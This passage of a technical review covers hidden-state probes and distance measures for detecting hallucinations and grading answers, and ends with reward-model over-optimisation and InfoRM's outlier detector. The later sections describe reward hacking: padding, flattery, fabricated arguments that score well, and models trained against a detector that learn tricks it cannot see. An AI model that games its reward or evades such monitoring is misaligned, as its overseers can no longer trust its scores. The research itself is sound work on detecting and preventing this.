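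| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 2, 7 billion | Llama 2, 13 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on web documents | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| News summaries | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| Questions on Wikipedia passages (SQuAD) | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| Questions in a conversation (CoQA) | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.84 |

The first two tasks have longer texts and human labels, and Oblovatny and colleagues consider them closer to real use. A language model labelled the answers in the other two. A further test on BBC summaries gave AUROCs between 0.55 and 0.60. (One table gives much higher figures for it, but they are identical to the SQuAD results and are evidently a copying error.)

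Oblovatny and colleagues also tried choosing the heads without labelled hallucinations, using natural language inference data, which consist of pairs of sentences labelled by whether the first supports or contradicts the second. Heads chosen on one such dataset, SNLI, gave an AUROC on SQuAD of 0.86 for Mistral and 0.94 for the larger Llama 2. Heads chosen on another, MNLI, gave 0.41 and 0.43, which is worse than guessing. Someone without labelled hallucinations couldn't have known which dataset to use.

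The approach may also miss an answer that wrongly swaps two names from the document. Such an answer uses the document's own words, so its vectors may stay close to the prompt's.

### Changes from layer to layer

Other methods track how a representation changes across layers instead of measuring its position at one layer. Trajectory volatility measures how much a text's distance from a reference set changes between neighbouring layers. Chain-of-embedding needs no reference set and measures how far a text's average vector moves from each layer to the next and how much its direction changes.

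Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, look for signs that a model is using stored knowledge. Each layer first adds information from other tokens to a token's vector, through attention. It then adds the output of a block called the MLP, where language models are thought to store much of their factual knowledge. If ẽ is the vector after attention and m is the MLP's output, the new vector is

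e = ẽ + m

Xu and colleagues measure how much m contributes to e for the last token of the question. They calculate how much the sum of the absolute values in e would fall without ẽ and without m, then express each fall as a share. For example, if ẽ = (3, 0) and m = (0, 1), then e = (3, 1). The sum of 4 would fall by 3 without ẽ and by 1 without m, so the MLP's share is 25%. They also count what the MLP adds to earlier tokens, since attention carries some of that to the last token in the next layer.

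A large contribution need not change the answer. Doubling every number in a vector leaves the ranking of possible next tokens the same, but rotating the vector can put a different token first. Xu and colleagues therefore also track how far the last token's vector rotates and how well the change agrees with the direction that most vectors share. They use these three signals to adjust the model's confidence, because they think large contributions and rotations in the shared direction suggest that the model knows the answer. A model that has learned a popular misconception might show the same signs, because the misconception is stored knowledge too.

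The adjusted confidence then decides whether the system answers or says that it doesn't know. The threshold comes from a set of calibration questions with known answers. By Bayes' rule,

P(correct | answered) = P(answered | correct) · P(correct) / P(answered)

Suppose a model would get 40% of questions right, and the system answers only half of all questions, including 80% of those the model would get right. Then 0.8 · 0.4 / 0.5, or 64%, of the answers it gives are correct. A better confidence score raises this share by keeping more of the correct answers while the system still answers half of the questions.

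Xu and colleagues derive a lower bound on it that holds with a limited number of calibration questions, if new questions are like the calibration questions. But they set P(correct) equal to the share of calibration questions that the model got right, which is only an estimate. With 100 questions and a true rate of 40%, this estimate has a standard error of about five percentage points.

Across six datasets, an average of 75.0% of the answers given were correct, the highest of the methods compared. This figure depends on how hard the questions are and how many the system declines to answer, so it can't be compared with an AUROC or a PRR.

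### Distances to correct and incorrect answers

If wrong answers differ from correct ones in a consistent way, a second reference set can reveal it. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bolster Hallucination Detection via Prompt-Guided Data Augmentation*, fit one Gaussian to truthful answers and another to hallucinated ones. Their score is the difference between the two distances:

δ = D_hallucinated − D_truthful

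An answer at a distance of 5 from the hallucinated set and 2 from the truthful one has δ = 3, so a high δ should mean the answer is probably true. The paper's explanation has this reversed, which contradicts its formula. Sehwag and colleagues had used the same kind of difference for images when they gave their detector a few examples of the OOD data.

The second reference can remove the noise that hides small shifts from an ordinary distance. In the earlier example with 1,000 features, bad texts differed from good ones only by a shift of 3 in one feature, and distance from the good texts had an AUROC of about 0.56. If the score is instead the difference between the squared distances to the two groups, the other 999 features cancel, which leaves

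(z₁ − 3)² − z₁² = 9 − 6z₁

The score now depends only on z₁, the shifted feature, and has an AUROC of about 0.98. When the two groups have the same covariance, as they do here, the difference between the squared distances is a linear function of the representation, like the output of a linear classifier.

Li, Zhang and colleagues' method, called PALE, doesn't need people to label answers. It prompts a language model, usually Claude, to write a truthful answer and a false one to each question, so the prompts supply the labels. It then keeps only the five widest directions of each set. The table compares PALE's AUROC with that of the best of eleven other methods in each test:

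| Model | TruthfulQA | TriviaQA | CoQA | TyDi QA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.73 vs 0.82 | 0.80 vs 0.76 | 0.58 vs 0.74 | 0.85 vs 0.79 |
| OPT | 0.74 vs 0.68 | 0.74 vs 0.71 | 0.79 vs 0.71 | 0.81 vs 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.84 vs 0.74 | 0.78 vs 0.72 | 0.79 vs 0.71 | 0.73 vs 0.68 |

PALE was the best method in 10 of the 12 tests. Both exceptions involved Llama. On TruthfulQA, asking Llama to evaluate its own answer worked better. On CoQA, PALE was only a little better than guessing, and even perplexity did better, scoring 0.70.

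In an ablation on TruthfulQA, using both reference sets gave an AUROC 11.7% higher on average than using truthful answers alone, and 39.0% higher than using hallucinated answers alone. On all four datasets, PALE also beat an ordinary classifier trained to separate the two sets. Li, Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the classifier's tendency to overfit.

False answers written on request may differ from the mistakes a model makes by itself. A model told to invent something might write a more obvious falsehood than "Sydney", and a detector could learn to recognise that style. PALE's results on real answers show that the two kinds have something in common, at least in most of these tests. But *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* warns that success on one kind of hallucination doesn't show that a detector will work equally well on another.

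## Grading text by training on hidden states

A grader with quality labels can ignore most of a representation. In the earlier example, where good and bad texts differ by 3 along one of 1,000 features, position along that feature has an AUROC of about 0.98. A probe learns from labelled texts which direction to use. The usual kind is a logistic regression on the representation f(x):

P(good | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · f(x) + b)))

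The vector w contains one weight per feature, and b is a constant. Training adjusts w and b to make the labels as probable as possible. A feature unrelated to quality should get a weight near zero, and the signs of the other weights indicate whether higher or lower values of those features are better.

How well this works depends on the number of labels. Suppose that in the same example we estimate w by subtracting the mean representation of n bad texts from that of n good ones. Each of the 999 irrelevant features then gets a small random weight, and together these weights add noise to the score:

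AUROC ≈ Φ(9 / √(2 · (9 + 2,000/n)))

The AUROC is about 0.73 with 20 texts of each kind, 0.88 with 100, and 0.97 with 1,000. Cutting the representation to 50 features would raise the AUROC with 20 texts to 0.96, provided the one useful feature was among the 50.

### INSPECTOR

Zhuochun Li, Yong Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM-as-a-Judge*, suspected that judging an answer takes less ability than writing one. If so, a model too weak to write a reliable judgement might still represent how good an answer is. Their grader, INSPECTOR, works as follows:

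1. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model answers questions from GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH (harder mathematics) and GPQA (graduate-level science).
2. DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, scores each answer from 1 to 5 on five aspects: consistency with the problem, logic, informativeness, fluency and factual accuracy.
3. A small model reads a prompt containing the question, the answer and instructions for scoring one aspect. It doesn't write anything.
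4. INSPECTOR pools the token vectors at each layer, usually by averaging them, and reduces the result to 50 principal components. It adds a few statistics, such as the vector's length.
5. A simple classifier learns to predict DeepSeek's score from the most useful layers.

A second version of the task asks only whether the score is high (4 or 5) or low. The results use F1, which combines precision P, the share of answers given a label that deserve it, with recall R, the share of answers deserving a label that get it. The formula is 2PR/(P + R), and the reported figure averages it over the labels, weighted by how common each one is. The table gives this figure in percent, averaged over the five aspects:

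| Benchmark and task | Qwen3 0.6B, prompted | Qwen3 0.6B, fine-tuned | Qwen3 0.6B, probe | Llama 3.1 8B, prompted | Llama 3.1 8B, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 1 to 5 | 19 | 19 | 47 | 18 | 44 |
| MATH, 1 to 5 | 18 | 19 | 55 | 30 | 59 |
| GPQA, 1 to 5 | 17 | 22 | 54 | 22 | 50 |
| GSM8K, high or low | 48 | 48 | 74 | 43 | 72 |
| MATH, high or low | 55 | 49 | 80 | 69 | 82 |
| GPQA, high or low | 51 | 54 | 78 | 62 | 80 |

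The probes generally did much better than the same models prompted for a score, but the gap was sometimes small. On the high-or-low task for the informativeness of MATH answers, the prompted Llama model had an F1 of 86.7% and its probe had 88.1%. The smallest model's probe was about as good as the probe of a model 13 times its size.

The comparison with fine-tuning is weaker than it looks because the datasets were very small for fine-tuning a language model. DeepSeek gave most answers top marks, so Zhuochun Li and colleagues balanced each dataset by keeping only as many answers with each score as there were with the rarest score. Only 17 of about 7,500 GSM8K answers got a 1 for fluency, which left 85 answers, 68 for training and 17 for testing. The largest balanced dataset had 568 for training and 142 for testing.

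The baselines appear to have learned almost nothing from them. Since the five scores are equally common and only 4 and 5 count as high, a grader that labels every answer "low" is right about 60% of the time. Its F1 is 75% for "low" and 0% for "high", which averages to 45% when weighted by how common each label is. A fine-tuned RoBERTa, an older language model used as another baseline, scored between 43.6% and 46.9%, and all 15 of its results match what it would get by always answering "low".

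In the transfer test, probes for the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 were trained on either GSM8K or MATH and tested on the other. F1 for predicting a high or low score fell from between 72% and 93% to between 24% and 63%. The paper calls this comparable to performance on the original benchmark, but only four of the ten results beat the F1 from always answering "low". F1 for predicting the 1-to-5 score fell to between 10% and 28%, while random guessing would get about 20%. INSPECTOR's probes therefore seem to need new labels for each kind of question, even when both kinds are mathematics.

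### Another model's opinion as the target

INSPECTOR's probes learn to predict how DeepSeek-V3 would rate an answer. If DeepSeek-V3 overrates long solutions, a perfect probe will overrate them too, and this will count as success on the test.

How much this matters depends on the aspect being graded. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared 42 model judges with people on text in eight Indian languages. On subjective criteria, the judges agreed with one another as much as people did, but they agreed with people only 58% to 66% as much as people agreed with one another. Averaging several judges didn't help, because it moved the scores towards what the judges had in common. Most of the gap closed on the one criterion with a checkable answer, so DeepSeek's scores are probably a better training target for the logic of a mathematical solution than for its fluency.

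One of INSPECTOR's experiments tests more than agreement with DeepSeek. Zhuochun Li and colleagues used the probes to rank training answers, then fine-tuned a Llama 2 model on the best ones. That model did about as well as one trained on DeepSeek's selection, and usually better than one trained on a random selection.

### Ratings from probabilities and hidden states

Prompted judges are limited partly because they must give whole-number ratings. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) had 12 judges rate each response ten times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens. The most consistent judges gave their own most common rating 70% to 80% of the time, and others only 40% to 50%. Ties were also frequent. On a 1-to-5 scale, Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters gave the response that GPT-4 preferred a higher rating in 50.1% of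 pairs and gave both responses the same rating in 42.5%.

They compared written scores with three alternatives. A probability-weighted rating uses the probability p(n) that the model gives to each whole number n as its next token:

rating = Σ_n n · p(n)

If a model gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 to the scores 7, 8 and 9, the rating is their weighted average, 7.6. With probabilities of 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05, it is 7.25. The most probable score is 7 in both cases. The second alternative is to ask the model whether the response is good and use the probability of "yes" as the rating. The third is to train a probe on responses labelled good or bad, using the hidden state at the point where the model would write its rating.

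The table gives results for Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, and the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3. "Pairs" is the average accuracy over ten benchmarks in choosing the better of two responses, with ties broken at random. "Ratings" is the average correlation with human or GPT-4 scores over seven benchmarks. "Ranking" is the rank correlation with GPT-5 Mini's ordering of 22 models' responses to the same prompt:

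| Method | Pairs, Phi-4 | Pairs, Qwen3 | Ratings, Phi-4 | Ratings, Qwen3 | Ranking, Phi-4 | Ranking, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written score, 1 to 10 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Probability-weighted | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.42 | −0.15 |
| Probability of "yes" | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Probe | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.46 |

For Phi-4, weighting the scores by probability did as well as the probe on pairs and needed no labels. The probe was more useful where the output probabilities were unreliable. Prometheus, a model trained as a judge, could not follow the new prompts, and its accuracy with them was close to zero. A probe on its hidden states chose the better response 73% of the time, compared with 66% for its written scores.

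Probes did worse than written scores at matching ratings of single responses. Girrbach and colleagues suggest that training on good-or-bad labels pushes a probe's outputs towards the extremes, which lowers their correlation with ratings on a 1-to-5 scale.

The source of the labels mattered too. The probes in the table were trained on GPT-4's preferences. Another version did without those preferences and labeled every response from a strong model as good and every response from a weak one as bad. It did about as well on pairs, but its ranking correlation was only 0.33 for Phi-4 and 0.37 for Qwen3. Human preferences from a public voting site gave too weak a signal to be useful.

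Probes also have practical drawbacks. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) notes that they require access to hidden states and may need retraining whenever the judge changes.

### Probes trained on human relevance labels

Search relevance is one task where probes can be tested against human labels. *LLMs Encode Relevance as a Layer-Wise Cross-Lingual Signal* (Bernardelle, Mohtadi and colleagues, 2026) used 11,386 query-passage pairs that human assessors had graded from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (most relevant). Six models with 4 to 9 billion parameters generated a grade for each pair, and a linear probe predicted the human grade from the hidden state at the last token of the prompt.

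All passages for a query went into the same part of the data, so a probe could not gain from having seen the query in training. The researchers chose the layer on validation data. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If a grader agrees with people on 80% of pairs and chance alone would give 60%, kappa is 0.5. For the four grades they used a weighted version, in which an error of two grades costs four times as much as an error of one. The table also gives results for a simpler task, where grades 2 and 3 count as relevant and the others don't:

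| Model | Four grades, written | Four grades, probe | Relevant or not, written | Relevant or not, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.430 | 0.395 | 0.333 | 0.272 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.439 | 0.427 | 0.353 | 0.298 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.419 | 0.443 | 0.375 | 0.324 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.255 | 0.322 | 0.168 | 0.248 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 0.239 | 0.393 | 0.165 | 0.237 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.242 | 0.321 | 0.182 | 0.237 |

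The probes did better than the written grades on Llama, Aya and Gemma, but on the Qwen models the written grades were mostly as good or better. When grade 1 also counted as relevant, the probes did better on every model except Qwen2.5.

The three models with weak written grades scored passages too highly. Aya gave the top grade to 37.0% of passages, while the assessors gave it to 5.7%. A probe trained on human labels learns how rare the top grade is, but the prompted model was not given those labels. Some of the probes' advantage may therefore come from using the scale correctly, which a prompted judge could also learn from a few labelled examples.

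In a separate test on seven languages, including Arabic, Swahili and Telugu, probes trained in one language did worse in another but still detected some of the signal.

### Surface features of the answer

A probe with a high AUROC may be detecting something anyone could see in the text. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked models to write the conclusion that follows from a set of logical premises. Two large language models labelled each conclusion as correct or not and agreed on at least 99% of them. Probes on the hidden states of a 4-billion-parameter model predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.818 under strict labels and 0.837 under lenient ones.

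But ten surface features of the answer, such as its length, format and completeness, gave 0.947 and 0.970. Combining them with the hidden states didn't improve the prediction. The model mostly failed by writing fragments and half-finished conclusions, so a grader could spot many errors without following the logic.

Poor labels can hide this problem. When Villuri and colleagues labelled answers by matching keywords, the probes had an AUROC of 0.856 and the surface features 0.870. Keyword matches depend partly on an answer's wording and length, so any representation that includes those features will predict them. Testing on new problems didn't expose the error, because their labels had the same flaw. Even before the model had written anything, four measures of the question's difficulty, including the number of premises, predicted success better than any probe did.

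A probe's high score on ordinary generated answers is therefore weak evidence that hidden states contain information about quality, though they may still contain it. INSPECTOR doesn't include a comparison with surface features, and some of its best results come from very early layers. For the consistency of GPQA answers, the best layer was layer 2 of the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3, by which point the model can have done little of the computation needed to determine whether a solution fits the problem.

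### When the answer is already in the output

Villuri and colleagues then designed a task with fewer surface clues. A model reads the premises and a proposed conclusion, and answers YES or NO. Half of the 1,200 conclusions are valid. Each of the others differs from a valid one by a single edit, such as swapping who did what to whom.

Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters answered YES every time, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. A probe on its hidden states separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964, even on kinds of argument the probe had not been trained on. Word overlap with the premises gave an AUROC of only 0.759. The probe still had an AUROC of 0.897 when invalid conclusions used the same words as valid ones.

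Part of the probe's success came from how plausible the conclusion sounded by itself, since its AUROC was still 0.817 without the premises. For conclusions with swapped roles, removing the premises lowered the AUROC from 0.915 to 0.592, so in those cases the probe must have relied on how the conclusion related to the premises.

Most of this signal was also in the model's output. The margin, which is the logit for YES minus the logit for NO, had an AUROC of 0.887 without any training. Suppose valid conclusions have margins around 8 and invalid ones around 6. The model outputs YES for both because it does so whenever the margin is above 0, but a threshold of 7 would separate them. Fitting one such threshold raised accuracy from 50% to 81%, and showing the model four worked examples had nearly the same effect.

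With larger models, the margin already did so well that a probe could add little. At 4 billion parameters, the AUROC was 0.979 for the margin and 0.989 for the probe, and at 8 billion, 0.980 and 0.989. The generous relevance grades could have a similar cause, and a comparison with recalibrated grades would test this.

### What a convincing comparison needs

The most direct test of hidden states is whether they improve a prediction that already uses all the information available without them, including the text, the difficulty of the question and the output probabilities. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), adding hidden states to such a baseline raised AUROC by about 0.05 when predicting whether an answer would be correct. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), hidden states raised accuracy by 2.4 percentage points over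 the best baseline built from the prompt, but this gain was within the variation between test runs.

*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* first put 24,576 hidden-state values and a handful of surface features into one probe. The surface features got 0.011% of the weight, and the combined probe did no better than hidden states alone, which made the surface features look useless. Compressing the hidden states before adding the surface features fixed the problem.

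Another approach is to use examples whose surface features are misleading. *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026) uses LLMBar, a benchmark whose adversarial part pairs each good answer with a worse one that looks better. The verdicts of 50 LLM judges matched human labels only 45.6% of the time, after averaging over both orders of the answers. Probes on the same judges matched the labels 84.6% of the time.

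That result also needs a control, because always choosing the shorter answer was right 79.9% of the time. A probe could learn this rule from the labels, which a prompted judge isn't given. Mukherjee and Sitaram therefore removed the part of the hidden states that could be predicted from nine surface features, including length and position. The probes' accuracy fell to 68.6%, compared with 50.7% when the labels were shuffled, so about half of their advantage over guessing remained. On a subset balanced for length, the probes were 68.4% accurate and the judge's verdicts 48.2%.

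These controls cover only the features that someone thought to measure. The overall pattern also suggests caution, because probes gained most where length predicted the human labels well. The table shows six of the eight benchmarks, with a score for how well it did so:

| Benchmark | Length score | Accuracy of verdicts | Accuracy of probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench 2 | 0.96 | 0.684 | 0.907 |
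| LLMBar, adversarial | 0.80 | 0.456 | 0.846 |
| MT-Bench | 0.62 | 0.697 | 0.756 |
| Arena | 0.59 | 0.616 | 0.631 |
| JudgeBench | 0.52 | 0.545 | 0.548 |
| HH-RLHF | 0.49 | 0.582 | 0.555 |

The probes had no advantage on two further tasks, where the judge scored one answer at a time against written criteria. This conflicts with INSPECTOR's large gains on single answers. INSPECTOR used mostly much smaller models, took its target labels from DeepSeek's judgments, and had no controls for surface features. Any of these could explain the difference.

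Misleading test data can also strengthen the case for a probe. *Structured but Silent* (2026) trained probes to predict what kind of capability a request calls for, rather than quality. On 220 requests with deceptive wording, a Llama 3.1 probe's accuracy fell from 94% to 60%, while classifiers that used only the text fell to between 36% and 39%. The probe had clearly relied on more than wording, though wording played some part.

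A convincing study of quality would combine these controls with human labels or checkable answers, keep whole queries or types of problem out of training, and test on far more than 17 answers.

### Critiques as labels

A model can learn to grade text from passages paired with written comments, without numerical scores, because a comment such as "this drags on" is already a judgement. Matiana, Smith and colleagues (2021) built a story grader this way in *Cut the CARP*. They collected about 1.4 million critiques of passages from more than 80,000 unpublished stories.

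CARP has one encoder for passages and another for critiques. It uses a contrastive loss like the ones for images, but each matching pair is a passage and its critique.

Critics often quote the passage, so a network could match critiques to passages by the quotations alone, without learning anything about criticism. To prevent this, Matiana and colleagues used a marker to replace any phrase of four or more words that appeared in both texts, and they replaced names with generic ones.

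To grade a new story, a user picks a critique, and CARP measures the story's cosine similarity to it, averaged over several paraphrases of the critique. If a story scores 0.30 for "This is boring" and 0.12 for "This is really exciting", a reader is more likely to find it boring than exciting. The critique's wording gives the score a direction, which a plain distance lacks, but the user still has to decide which critiques matter. For example, a high similarity to "This is really depressing" could be a good sign for a tragedy.

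The largest version matched only 17.6% of held-out passages with the right critique. This figure understates the model's ability, because a comment like "I think you can cut this" fits thousands of passages. For the same reason, the training loss must often push a passage away from critiques that suit it.

In the human test, 200 people read three stories each and chose from nine critiques. CARP's scores were closer to their choices than a 6-billion-parameter language model's scores were, whether that model was prompted or fine-tuned on the same critiques. Larger versions of CARP did better. But the test used only seven stories, too few to show how well CARP works on fiction in general.

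*Robust Preference Learning for Storytelling via Contrastive Reinforcement Learning* (Castricato, Havrilla and colleagues, 2022) used CARP to train a story generator, rewarding it for stories similar to a chosen critique. With some critiques the generator learned nothing, partly because CARP gave most stories middling scores. With others it learned to exploit the score, and its writing collapsed.

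To address this, they replaced free-form critiques with a few distinct categories. They grouped the critique vectors into 91 clusters and labelled the clusters by hand, though about half of the critiques didn't fit any cluster. They then trained a new version of CARP on six well-separated categories, with 1,000 examples of each. In a study with human readers, a 750-million-parameter generator trained with this version matched the requested qualities better than a prompted 20-billion-parameter model.

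## Flagging responses that exploit a reward model

The story generator that learned to exploit CARP's scores is one case of a general problem. A grader is most reliable on texts like those in its training data, but a model trained to raise the grader's score may start writing other kinds of text. An anomaly detector can help by flagging responses that lie outside the range where the grader's score can be trusted. This doesn't require judging quality, and it is closer to what distance measures.

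### Reward models and over-optimisation

A reward model is a grader that learns from comparisons. People see two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. The reward model, usually a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number, gives each response a reward r. The Bradley-Terry formula turns the difference between two rewards into a probability:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

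Training minimises −log P for the responses that people chose. If the chosen response has a reward of 2 and the other has 1, P is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback makes a language model's high-reward responses more probable. Developers often add a penalty based on KL divergence, which keeps the model's token probabilities close to their starting values.

Rare errors in the reward model matter much more when a system optimizes for high reward. Best-of-N sampling, for example, generates N responses and keeps the one with the highest reward. Suppose 1% of a model's responses contain a trick that gets a very high reward even though the response is bad. The chance that best-of-N sampling keeps one of these responses is 9.6% for N = 10, 63% for N = 100 and 99.4% for N = 512.

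Researchers call the exploitation of a reward model reward hacking or over-optimisation. Common tricks include padding, flattery and attractive formatting. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), strong optimisation pushes a model towards responses that were rare in the reward model's training data, where the score depends mostly on superficial signs of quality.

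Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people. As the language model moved away from its starting point, the gold reward first rose and then stalled or fell.

How far a model can usefully move depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treat the quality of each possible response as an independent Gaussian draw with standard deviation σ. They prove that the average improvement over the starting model is at most

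σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where K is the KL divergence from the starting model, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all possible responses that suit a given prompt. The logarithm makes extra data surprisingly weak. With p = 1, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the ceiling set by the data only from 4.2σ to 5.2σ. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, a law of this form fitted the results closely, with an R² of 0.97 to 0.99.

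### InfoRM's compressed representation

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, designed a reward model, InfoRM, whose representation should keep only what matters for preferences. For each response, an encoder outputs a mean m_i and a standard deviation s_i for each of 128 or 256 features, then draws the feature's value from that Gaussian. A small network converts the resulting vector into a reward. Training minimises the preference loss plus a cost for each response:

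β · Σ_i ½ (m_i² + s_i² − 1 − log s_i²)

This sum is the KL divergence from a standard Gaussian, and β sets its weight. A feature with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every response adds no penalty, but it is pure noise. A feature with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5 adds about 2.3 before multiplying by β. Training therefore favors keeping only features that help to predict preferences.

The reward depends on this vector alone, so any trick that raises the reward must also move the vector. The detector looks for vectors that have moved unusually far:

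1. Collect responses that the language model wrote before reinforcement learning, and fit a mean and covariance to their vectors.
2. Compute the squared Mahalanobis distance of each response from the model during or after reinforcement learning.
3. Flag the response if a chi-squared test gives a probability below 1%. With 128 features, this means a squared distance above about 168.
4. Use the share of responses flagged as a measure of how severe the exploitation is.

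Miao and colleagues first discard reference responses far from the mean, so that the rest are closer to Gaussian. This shrinks the estimated spread, so the detector should flag more than 1% of ordinary responses. They also apply a mapping to make responses that exploit the reward model stand out more. The share flagged is therefore more useful for tracking a trend during training than for counting such responses.

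An earlier version, *InfoRM* (2024), grouped responses into clusters and measured how far each cluster was from the nearest response written before reinforcement learning. In a test with a gold reward model, when 25% of the preference labels were wrong, training against an ordinary reward model became unstable and the gold reward fell, while training against InfoRM remained stable.

### Outliers and exploitation

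Miao and colleagues tested the newer detector on Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen 2.5 models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using prompts from 15 datasets. GPT-4 labelled a response as exploiting the reward model if it was severely repetitive, refused a harmless request or strayed far from the question. Across the models and datasets, these responses had much larger distances than the others, which stayed close to the reference responses. The paper shows this separation in plots, so it can't be compared directly with the AUROCs of other detectors.

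They also tried simpler distances on one model and dataset. The Euclidean distances of exploiting and normal responses overlapped heavily, and the cosine distances were nearly all close to zero. Dividing by the spread in each direction seems to matter here, as it did for images of house numbers.

When a language model was trained against an ordinary reward model, the share of its responses that the detector flagged was low at first and then rose sharply. Stopping training when this share rose gave a better final model, as judged by GPT-4, than using a KL penalty. Choosing β by the share flagged also gave the same value as choosing it by GPT-4's judgements. These results are stronger evidence than the plots because they show that the detector can help with training decisions.

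The labels are probably adequate for the faults they cover. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025), by an overlapping group of researchers, reports that people agreed with GPT-4's labels over 95% of the time. But these faults are easy to see. For example, one response that exploits the reward model answers a question about soil for cacti and then gives unrelated advice on moving a succulent outdoors. Training against the ordinary reward model also made responses much longer, so length alone might identify many of the exploiting responses. Miao and colleagues' detector needs the same kind of control that probes do, but they don't compare it with length or a count of repeated phrases.

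Subtler exploits could be harder to detect. Wang and colleagues point out that a flawed grader may give a valid proof and a fabricated argument the same score. If the fabricated argument also has a vector typical of good proofs, it will get a high reward and a normal distance.

### Penalising distance during training

Miao and colleagues also used the distance to prevent exploitation. During reinforcement learning, they replaced the reward with

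r(x) − γ · D(x)

where D(x) is the Mahalanobis distance and γ sets the strength of the penalty. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each Llama 2 model's responses, with ties left out. The first and third columns contain mostly general requests, and the other two test safety:

| Comparison | Anthropic, helpful | Anthropic, harmless | AlpacaFarm | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InfoRM vs ordinary reward model | 58.5% vs 13.9% | 63.6% vs 7.6% | 55.1% vs 15.6% | 65.1% vs 7.2% |
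| InfoRM with distance penalty vs InfoRM alone | 28.2% vs 24.2% | 39.2% vs 16.3% | 28.6% vs 27.6% | 41.3% vs 18.1% |
| InfoRM with distance penalty vs InfoRM with KL penalty | 57.0% vs 13.0% | 30.0% vs 24.2% | 40.6% vs 18.6% | 31.5% vs 27.3% |

Most of the improvement over the ordinary reward model comes from InfoRM itself. The distance penalty added a clear benefit on the safety prompts, where exploitation was most common, but little on general requests. It outperformed the KL penalty mainly on general requests. The KL penalty apparently controlled exploitation almost as well on the safety prompts, but held back improvement elsewhere. Miao and colleagues attribute this to the KL penalty restricting every token, whereas the distance penalty restricts only the compressed representation of the whole response.

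Subtracting the distance also has a theoretical justification. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features. If a feature hardly varies in the preference data, the comparisons constrain its weight only weakly, and the likely error in the weight is proportional to 1/√λ, where λ is the feature's variance. A response that lies y from the mean along that feature can then have a reward error proportional to y/√λ, whose square is one term of the squared Mahalanobis distance. Miao and colleagues show that subtracting a multiple of the distance gives the lowest reward that is still reasonably consistent with the comparisons.

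The proof assumes that the reward is linear in the features, although InfoRM computes it with a small neural network. It also assumes that the preference data and the reference responses come from the same distribution, but in the experiments the preference data came from Anthropic's datasets and the reference responses came from models fine-tuned on ShareGPT conversations. The distance therefore measures how far the language model has moved from its starting point, which may differ from its distance from the reward model's training data.

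### When a response is unusual because it is better

Reinforcement learning is supposed to change a model's responses, so a large distance can be a sign of success. The penalty is the same for a response that deserves its high reward as for one that exploits an error in the reward model. With 128 features, a typical distance is about √128, or 11.3. If γ is 0.1, a response at a distance of 31.3 loses 2 points relative to a typical one. By the Bradley-Terry formula, that is enough to cancel the advantage of a response that people would prefer to the typical one 88% of the time.

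This may have done little harm in Miao and colleagues' tests, since responses without labelled faults stayed close to the reference set. But a model that learned to solve problems it previously couldn't might move much further from that set than one that mainly learned a better style.

Training against the detector can also make it less informative. Like an attacker who adapts to a detector, a model trained with the distance penalty benefits from tricks that raise its reward without increasing its distance. A low share of flagged responses after such training is weak evidence that exploitation has stopped, because the training pushed that share down. GPT-4's labels and preferences are a better check, and both suggest that the penalty reduced real exploitation. However, when Miao and colleagues compared exploitation under several competing reward models, they measured it only by outliers in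 InfoRM's representation.

More training could still make the detector useless. Wang and colleagues warn that models and graders that adapt to each other often end up with the same blind spots. A developer could keep a second detector out of training and use it only for monitoring, though exploits that neither detector recognises would still get through.

### Ordinary reward-model features

Miao and colleagues consider the link between outliers and exploitation unique to InfoRM's compressed representation. In an ordinary reward model, the vectors were more scattered, and some outliers were responses that did not exploit the model. This comparison is also based on plots, and no independent group appears to have published a replication of it or of InfoRM's detector.

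Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, got useful warnings from an ordinary reward model with a different detector. They trained a small network to reproduce the reward model's hidden state h(x) on typical responses. If its prediction is g(x), the adjusted reward is

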